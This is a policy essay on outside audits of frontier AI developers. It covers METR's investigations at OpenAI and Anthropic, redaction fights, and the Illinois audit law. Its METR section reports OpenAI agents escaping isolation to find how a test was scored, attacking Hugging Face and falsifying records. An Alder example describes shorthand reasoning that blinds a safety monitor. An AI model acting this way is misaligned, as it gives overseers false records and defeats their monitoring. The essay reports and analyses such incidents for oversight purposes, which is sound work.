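Auditors can reach two levels of the scale today, and neither rules out the possibility that the company deceived them. A regulator reading the report therefore can't rule it out either, but could at least require every report to state its level.

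### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

In November, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested the assumption, usual in arguments over access, that more is better. It also examined two other resources: data, meaning the number of questions an auditor may put to a model, and compute, meaning the size of the tool that analyses the answers.

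The researchers used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor and trained it to do one audit task. They gave it different amounts of each resource and measured its performance. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's final output. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind that output, then the model's internal layers one by one, starting nearest the output. For every combination of resources *r*, the researchers recorded P(*r*), the best score that any of their probe designs achieved. They then connected the combinations with equal scores to see whether more of one resource could make up for less of another.

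They did this for three tasks:

| Task | What the researchers audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers, with 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Data and compute |
| Detect a developer that substitutes false answers | 1,500 small classifiers, with up to 1,400 queries each | Access, especially to the early internal layers |
| Detect lies | Four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, with 100 to 3,000 queries each | Access to one internal layer; data and compute helped modestly |

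The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, or |E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0]|, where f(x) is the prediction and a marks the group. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 15 percentage points. An auditor can estimate this from outside by sending the model enough queries. In the second task, the developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor therefore can't trust the output, so it makes sense that looking inside the model was decisive.

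Results for lie detection were more mixed. Access to one internal layer made the crucial difference, and deeper access added little. More access sometimes didn't help at all with kinds of lies that were missing from the probe's training, but a larger probe still did.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies have some room to bargain. A company that refuses to open up its model could let the auditor run more queries instead, which may be a fair exchange in a fairness audit but would be a bad one in an audit meant to catch cheating. The practical advice for lawmakers is to decide what an auditor must find out before deciding what she may see.

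The experiments differ greatly from an audit like Alder's. Two of the three used tiny models that the researchers had trained themselves, and they knew the right answers in advance, which no real auditor does. P(*r*) is also a lower limit, since a cleverer probe might do better with the same resources. The paper has no figures on logs, documents or interviews, which a compliance audit mostly depends on, although the researchers say others could extend their method to documents and logs.

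### METR inside OpenAI

METR's 2026 publications give a better idea of what happens when outsiders examine a real developer. Each involved choices about questions, access and evidence that a compliance auditor would also face, though none is a compliance audit.

In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed with the company on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded subjects that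 a regulator would presumably want to know about first: the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and repair plans.

The investigators saw more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had made inaccessible after the incident, and they had to request data because they couldn't retrieve it from the company's systems themselves.

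OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and the company later supplied 1,196 records from a broader search. To check the larger set, the investigators took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. The auditor at Alder made a similar check when she compared the register with the logs.

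METR concluded that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. Auditors have always had to consider that managers might falsify evidence, but with AI agents they also have to consider that the system under examination might have done so without any manager knowing.

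The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, free of charge. They needed this much mostly because the records were far too long for three people to read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An office that wanted to re-perform even part of this work would need a similar budget or similar free access from the company.

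METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected judgment calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR would like fuller investigations after such incidents, to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks these investigations could take weeks or months. According to Goyal and colleagues, the break-in didn't meet California's definition of an incident that a developer must report, so no state office was waiting for the results.

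### METR inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined several questions, including whether the capabilities of the company's models were growing faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. These questions matter for safety because a company whose models speed up its own research could develop dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready for them.

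Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80%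 of the current speed-up, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

Staff perceived a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Both figures could be right, because one describes individual output and the other the company's rate of progress. Still, an evaluator who had only talked to people might have written a very different report. Chiodo's view that auditors primarily need access to people is less convincing here than it is for finding out who overrode a control.

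Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so METR's conclusion is hard for others to check.

The third piece of work, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was the closest to an ordinary audit. METR examined whether the evidence supported what Anthropic had written about itself in the August edition. It had reviewed the February edition in the same way and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample and the wording of the questions.

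For the August edition, METR could read a private version of the report and use the data from its eleven weeks inside the company. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The disagreement was over a small difference in a number. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally accurate, but METR suggested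 that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An official with only the public version could not have seen how close the estimate was to two.

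## Who decides what is redacted and published

A developer can usually remove parts of an auditor's report before anyone else reads it. One audit can therefore produce three versions: the auditor's full text, a copy for the government office and a copy for the public. Officials can judge only what their copy contains, so if the developer has cut the paragraph about a failed safeguard, they can't ask about the failure and may not know it happened. In Illinois, the office and the public will get the same redacted copy.

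### Trade secrets that are also evidence

Developers usually justify redactions on one of three grounds. Trade secrets include training methods and model design. Security covers details that would help someone break into the company or steal a model's weights. Public safety covers material that is dangerous in itself, such as a model's answers to questions about pathogens. California's SB 53 allows developers to redact the documents they publish for any of these reasons.

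Trade secrets cause the most trouble, because the secret may also be the evidence of risk. Suppose Alder discovers that its models run more cheaply if it trains them to reason in a terse shorthand. Alder also relies on monitoring software that reads the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and the software can't follow the shorthand. The auditor writes:

> In March, Alder began training its models to reason in shorthand, which cut running costs by 40%. Its monitoring software caught 91 of 100 planted violations before the change and 44 of 100 after it.

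A rival who read this would know what to try next, so Alder has a real secret to protect. Its lawyers send the office this version:

> In March, Alder [redacted: trade secret]. Its monitoring software caught [redacted: trade secret] planted violations.

A narrower cut would have protected the shorthand just as well:

> In March, Alder changed [redacted: trade secret]. Its monitoring software caught 91 of 100 planted violations before the change and 44 of 100 after it.

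With the narrower version, the official knows that a safeguard has become much weaker and can ask what Alder did about it. Even a fair redaction like this one leaves her knowing less than the auditor, because she can't tell whether Alder's repair is likely to work without seeing the shorthand.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, both companies privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the talks also covered having employees watch the evaluators at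 work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would further limit the supply of evaluators, who are already few.

By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one person. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

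Neither reply contradicts much of the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a company that can remove any confidential fact has much of the same power. Reuters saw an existing contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent.

Evaluators had already published minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They ask for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies, and protection from retaliation. These demands depend on one another, because control over findings is of little use to an evaluator who has seen almost nothing or who expects to lose her access after a harsh report. On 14 October, METR added further proposals, including private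 interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (includes SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator may publicly challenge |
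| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It may require redactions only in narrow areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR may explain what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the redactions. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks, but those inspectors work for the government and have legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

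SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has weaker rights and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. That requirement is easier to defend for this subject than for most, since a careless sentence could help someone build a weapon. But if no review appears, outsiders won't know whether SecureBio found nothing of interest or found something Anthropic didn't want to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

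### What OpenAI changed in the Hugging Face report

METR's August report on the Hugging Face break-in was published under older and looser terms. OpenAI had agreed in advance that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in general language, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe each redaction.

The private version contained more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, but they left out at least one because they weren't sure what it meant and thought a paraphrase would look more precise than it was. The limit on quotation therefore removed some of the content as well as the exact wording. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of an agent's name.

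The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers have to trust the investigators on this. They also have to trust that the changes in emphasis were harmless, because those changes, unlike redactions, are not marked in the text.

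Showing drafts to OpenAI also improved the report. After reading METR's draft of 7 August, OpenAI calculated that the first set of records covered only about 30% of the agents' activity, and it supplied the fuller set. A rule against showing drafts to the company would have protected METR's independence but might have made the report worse.

Some critics were more concerned about OpenAI's control over the scope. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation covered a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though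 their makers also care about intellectual property. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers and supported publication, and that the collaboration set an important precedent. It also published its own 38-page report, which covered the whole two-month episode in less depth. METR had not seen that report before publication and did not check it.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment

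Anthropic's redactions in November went much further and removed most of METR's best evidence. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic's cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed list of data METR had seen.

METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It added a table of the important evidence it could or could not discuss. METR said in its redaction statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, that some cuts are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

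Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

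This is the Alder problem in a real company, and McCandlish's second reason is serious. A list of the methods that doubled a leading developer's pace would interest every competitor. But readers need the same list to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to fit the evidence together, and other experts might have drawn a different conclusion had they read the same pages. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

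Neither of McCandlish's reasons explains why a government office with secure facilities shouldn't see the full text. The blogger thezvi accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but wants Congress to obtain the unredacted version, by subpoena if necessary.

McCandlish described this assessment, which began in August, as separate from the embedded evaluations announced in October, so METR was working at Anthropic under two sets of rules that autumn. Anthropic could cut anything that was not public from the assessment, but only material in a few narrow categories from the embedded work. Facts about what speeds up research don't obviously count as customer data, legal advice or model architecture, so Anthropic might have had to leave in more of the November evidence under the newer terms. METR's first reports as an embedded evaluator will show how narrowly Anthropic reads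 those categories.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

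The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

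Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something he shouldn't. Outsiders can't determine what happened without the investigation's findings. But whatever the three did, researchers at OpenAI now have a reason to check with a lawyer before answering METR's questions. A developer could reduce this caution by writing down in advance what staff may tell an evaluator. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the embedded METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Private interviews, which METR proposed five days after OpenAI announced the dismissals, would also help.

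### Safeguards for the public copy

The simplest safeguard is to require a written reason for every redaction. SB 53 already requires developers to describe the character and justification of redactions in the documents they publish, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. Written reasons give officials something to ask about and discourage companies from blacking out whole pages. However, the developer writes the reasons, and it can satisfy the rule by repeating "trade secret" for each redaction, which tells readers little.

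An auditor who has read both the unredacted and public versions of a report can judge whether the developer's reasons for redacting are sound. METR (2025) did this for an early Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found that the stated reasons justified the redactions on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also covers redactions, and Anthropic again supplied an unredacted copy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives a one-sentence assurance that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.

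An opinion like this takes almost no extra work, because the auditor has already done the reading. However, the auditor may want to be invited back, and the opinion covers only what the company removed from a finished text, not evidence it left out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerned an Anthropic report that had no specific redactions for METR to comment on but relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not examine whether leaving out the rest of that evidence was appropriate. An auditor's opinion should cover omissions as well as redactions.

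When the auditor and the company disagree about what to redact, someone else could decide. A start-up investor writing in the Financial Express proposes an independent reviewer with security expertise to decide what to withhold from the public version. The record would still show the auditor's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement. American judges have a similar role in public-records cases, where they can read the disputed pages in private before ruling. An independent reviewer would address the weakness of the other two safeguards, which leave the final decision to the company. But appeals take time, and a finding about an AI model can be out of date within weeks. The reviewer would also have to understand the material well enough to tell a real secret from an embarrassing fact, and few people who can do that have no ties to a developer.

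### Safeguards for the office's copy

An office that receives the full report can judge everything the auditor wrote. Such access is the only complete answer to the Alder problem, and whether officials should have it is a main subject of the bills in New York and Congress. It also creates a risk of leaks. Even METR, which routinely handles developers' secrets and sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026), has been attacked. METR's *Updates* reports that intruders stole a key to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A state office that held full reports from every large developer would be a more attractive target and might have weaker defences.

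The office could instead send an official to read the report at the developer's premises. That limits the number of copies, but the developer learns which pages interested her, and she can't go back to the report when a new incident makes an old paragraph important.

As a compromise, the auditor can write a main report that anyone may read in full and put the sensitive details in a confidential annex for the regulator. The public then gets a readable report without redactions, and the regulator has to secure perhaps 20 pages instead of 200. But findings that are merely embarrassing may end up in the annex too. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality control confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, and otherwise publishes them. A similar deadline could help here,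 because it would give an AI developer a reason to repair a weak safeguard, although some details, such as a recipe for a pathogen, should stay in the annex permanently.

Full copies and annexes need protection from public-records laws, which let anyone request documents that a government office holds. The federal law already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but an agency must apply the exemption to each request, and the requester can sue. SB 53 goes further and exempts incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risks as whole categories. Developers have less reason to write evasively if they know that competitors can't obtain the document through a records request.

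A blanket exemption also prevents journalists and researchers from finding out whether the office did anything with the report. This matters most under receipt-only filing, where the office may never read the report and nobody else is allowed to. A legislature could exempt the developer's secrets but keep the office's records public, such as the date an official read the report, the questions the official sent and whether the company answered them.

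## Illinois: a duty to receive the report, none to review it

From 2028, the largest AI developers will have to send a redacted audit report every year to the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, which is also its homeland security office. Neither office has to read it. The same law requires both offices to review reports of critical safety incidents, so the legislature could have required the same for audit reports but did not.

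### Who must hire an auditor, and when

The Illinois General Assembly passed the law as Public Act 104-0538. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large frontier developers don't have to adopt a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to hire an auditor. Few companies will qualify at first. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law covers large frontier developers wherever they are located if people in Illinois can use their models.

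The act sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit. The filing deadline runs from when the developer receives the report, so a slow audit delays the filing. An auditor who started in January 2028 would also have only a few days of compliance with the Illinois rules to examine, although the big developers already have frameworks because California requires them. The first informative reports may not arrive until late 2028 or 2029.

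### What the audit covers

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which requires a large developer to:

- write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework on ten subjects, and review it every year;
- publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework;
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model;
- send the emergency management agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models;
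- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its framework;
- describe and justify its redactions.

The audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in Section 15, or whistleblower protections. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes an audit of compliance with the whole act, which is too broad. An auditor could do everything the law requires without finding out whether the developer reported an incident to the state within the required 72 hours. She might find out indirectly, because she must check whether the company followed its framework, which has to describe how it identifies and responds to incidents.

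The ban on false statements could make the audit more thorough than it first appears. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier, announces that its newest model poses no serious biological risk. A less thorough auditor will probably only ask Alder's lawyers whether anyone has complained. An auditor who takes this part of Section 10 seriously has to ask whether the statement is true, which she can't determine by comparing dates on documents. The act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so she could stop once she had established that Alder had decent grounds, but even that would require some judgment about the quality of its tests.

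### The auditor's qualifications and access

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act has no register of auditors, no cooling-off period and no express ban on auditors reviewing their own work, all of which are in California law. The accepted auditing standards may fill part of this gap, since they have their own independence rules.

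The developer must give the auditor all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. The act doesn't mention interviews or access to the models, so a developer could argue that neither counts as "materials". To protect its secrets or public safety, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality.

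These restrictions reduce the risk of leaks, but they could make later review very difficult. If the auditor can't take notes away, her working papers may contain little more than her conclusions, and the act doesn't require her to keep any. It also makes no exception to her duty of confidentiality that would let her warn the state about a danger. If she reports a violation of the act, her firm may not retaliate against her, because the legislature amended the state's Whistleblower Act to forbid it, but the firm could still lose the client.

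### What the report must contain

The report has seven required parts:

1. a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
2. any material deviations, with an explanation and the rationale for each, and recommendations for improvement;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to run them and given them enough power;
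4. a list of the people who worked on the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
6. the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The third item is the most promising for a regulator because it can reveal weak controls before they lead to a broken promise. The sixth should let an official see whether a conclusion rests on logs or on conversations. But Illinois doesn't require the auditor to list what she asked for but didn't get, although California's AB 1405 will.

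Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the two offices. The act gives the offices only that redacted copy, although National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says they get full reports. The developer keeps the unredacted original for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

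### Incident reports and audit reports compared

| | Critical safety incident report | Audit report |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The developer | An outside auditor |
| Deadline | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 30 days after the developer receives the report |
| Contents | The date, why the event qualifies, and a short plain statement | The seven parts listed above |
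| Duty of the two offices | They "shall review" it | None after receipt |
| Sharing with lawmakers, the governor and other agencies | Expressly allowed | Not mentioned |
| The state's yearly report | Must include anonymised, combined information | May include findings |

The emergency management agency must send the first yearly report to the legislature and the governor by 1 January 2029. Each report must cover incidents, information that the agency "deems relevant" to frontier model safety, and recommended changes to the act. The agency could include audit findings as relevant information, but it could also legally omit them every year.

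This arrangement is odd because the offices must review incident reports, which mostly concern past harm, but may ignore the audit report, which is the document most likely to reveal a weak safeguard in time to fix it. Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened, such as a death after the developer lost control of a model. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

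However, the duty to review incidents requires little. The act doesn't define "review", set a deadline for it or require the offices to do anything afterwards, so an official could fulfil the duty by reading one page. The offices are also free to read the audit reports, and an interested official could read all of them, since only a few companies will file. But officials have no duty to read the audits, as they do to review incidents, so nobody could fault them under the act for stopping when budgets tighten or interest fades.

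### The unredacted copy

A separate clause entitles both offices to see the auditor's report "with redactions, upon request". This appears useless, because the offices and the public will already have a redacted copy. The act also exempts from public-records requests "any unredacted version" of the report in either office's possession, along with any working papers they receive, but it gives the state no clear way to obtain these documents.

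The bill's history explains part of the puzzle. An earlier draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 11 May, allowed redactions from the copy provided to the state on request "only to the extent required by federal law". The public would get a version without trade secrets, and the state could ask for nearly everything. That draft had no records exemption for the fuller copy, which would have worried company lawyers. Eight days later Edly-Allen filed a replacement, also titled *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). It added the exemption, but it also let developers make the same redactions from the state's copy as from the public one. Either change alone would have made sense as a response to worries about leaks. Together, they protect a fuller copy that developers no longer have to provide.

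The offices can argue for copies with fewer redactions. The act permits redactions when a developer "publishes" documents, and only those "necessary" to protect its secrets, security or public safety. Giving a copy to an office that must keep it confidential isn't publishing, and fewer redactions should be necessary. This reading would give effect to both the access clause and the exemption, and courts generally prefer interpretations that don't leave parts of a law without effect. A developer would answer that the access clause mentions redactions twice, and that the legislature removed a provision for nearly full access. The developer's argument seems slightly stronger, but the question is open.

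The exemption would also matter if the attorney general obtained the full report in another way, such as from a developer who volunteered it or through a demand for evidence after filing a lawsuit. The act doesn't give either office the power to demand documents before suing, although the attorney general may have such powers under other state laws.

### What could turn receipt into review

The emergency management agency doesn't have to wait for the legislature to fund its work. It must charge large frontier developers for the expense of administering the act. Each pays a pro rata share of the agency's estimated cost for the year, plus any shortfall from earlier years. The act sets no cap on these charges. If the agency estimated its costs at $3 million and divided them equally among six developers, each would pay $500,000, or 0.1% of the lowest revenue at which a company qualifies as a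 large frontier developer. The money doesn't guarantee that the agency can find suitable staff.

Reading audit reports seems to be an expense of administering the act, although a developer could object that the act doesn't require anyone to read them. Filing a non-compliant report is a violation, and an office can't tell whether a report complies without opening it. The agency would find it harder to charge for a laboratory that repeats the auditor's tests.

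Each developer must also name a contact person to receive inquiries about the act from the agency and other government bodies. Officials can take questions about a report to that person, but the act doesn't expressly require the contact to answer.

The attorney general can apply stronger pressure by suing. A large developer commits a violation if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to get the required audit, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue under the act. A journalist or a rival company can read the published report and complain about it, but the complaint goes no further if the attorney general's staff don't pursue it.

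The act's penalties don't apply to the auditor. An audit firm that signs a careless report risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit from its client, but the state can't fine it under this law or bar it from next year's audit.

### What an adverse finding does to the wording

A developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, so an auditor who reports the breach gives the attorney general initial evidence for a case. The developer pays for the audit report, must publish it, and must send it to the attorney general, the only official who can sue over the violation.

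At Alder, a safety assessment came 18 days late, and an administrator overrode the access control 60 times. The auditor could describe this as one late assessment or as 60 unauthorised overrides. The act doesn't specify how to count violations. One violation would cost Alder at most $1 million, while 60 could in theory cost $178 million. A court would probably count one, since Alder broke one promise about one model, but Alder's lawyers would still much prefer the first description and will push for it when they comment on the draft.

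The act makes this worse by using two different standards. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" and describes "material" deviations, but the penalty clause applies to any failure to comply with the framework. An auditor who mentions a small failure therefore gives the state evidence of a violation that she had no duty to mention. It is safer for her client if she treats the failure as immaterial and leaves it out. Financial auditors often put minor weaknesses in a private letter to management, and AI auditors could do the same, because Illinois would not require anyone to file the letter. The draft of 11 May would have prevented much of this, because it required the auditor to report "any identified instances of noncompliance".

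Auditors still have reasons to be frank. The lead auditor signs the report, which also names her team, so a later scandal would embarrass them personally. A clean opinion doesn't protect the developer from a lawsuit, and a developer that relies on a false one could also have to defend a misleading statement. The attorney general could add another reason by announcing that the office will seek small penalties, or none, for failures that an auditor reports candidly and the developer fixes quickly. The act leaves room for such a policy because it ties the penalty to severity, but the attorney general would have to read the reports to apply it.

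### Supporters and critics

Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, had already proposed a yearly outside audit in February 2025, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). At the signing ceremony he compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments made trustworthy with safeguards instead of bans, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, said Illinois was not willing to wait for Congress, and Governor JB Pritzker blamed federal inaction on special interests. These are reasons for having a law, but they don't explain why the state should collect audits without reviewing them.

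The bill met little resistance in the legislature. A Senate committee backed the second amendment by 13 votes to 0 (Illinois General Assembly, *Senate Bill No. 315*, 2026). Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against the bill, according to Dougherty, and the House vote was 110 to 0, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez praised its "enforceable accountability", which describes the penalties fairly but overstates the audit provisions.

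Trade groups objected that the audits were premature. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee that the state would be making private firms judge AI safety subjectively, without national standards or certification. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) answers that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop methods, and that checking a company against its own promises is a modest task. The second point is stronger, at least where the promises are specific, because the act gives nobody the job of developing those methods. The centre suggests that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. This would be cheap, and writing it would teach officials what to look for in a report.

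Kudon, a critic quoted in Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), also found the basis for an audit unclear, and feared that the bill would discourage people from adapting open-source models for fields such as law or medicine. For audits, the $500 million revenue threshold addresses most of this second concern, because a small firm that adapts someone else's model won't need one.

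Others thought the law required too little. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the next step should be for outside evaluators to judge the risks themselves and whether a model is ready for release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more favorable to the three state laws' approach, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If so, the published copy matters more than the filed one, and the limits on what developers may redact are very important.

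### Since July 2026

News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no lawsuit against the act, and no fee, filing form or audit guidance from the emergency management agency. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the federal government has not challenged the California and New York laws, but thinks the Illinois act may be more exposed to a challenge because it requires a yearly audit. The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements with AI companies, and the Illinois audit is compulsory.

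Congress could also displace the Illinois audit without a court case. The act tells the agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers may follow instead, if they require audits at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois audit. No federal audit proposal has yet become law (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*), but a pending bill contains a nearly identical compliance audit. A developer that chose the federal route might no longer have to send its audit report to Illinois, although breaking the federal rules would still violate the Illinois act.

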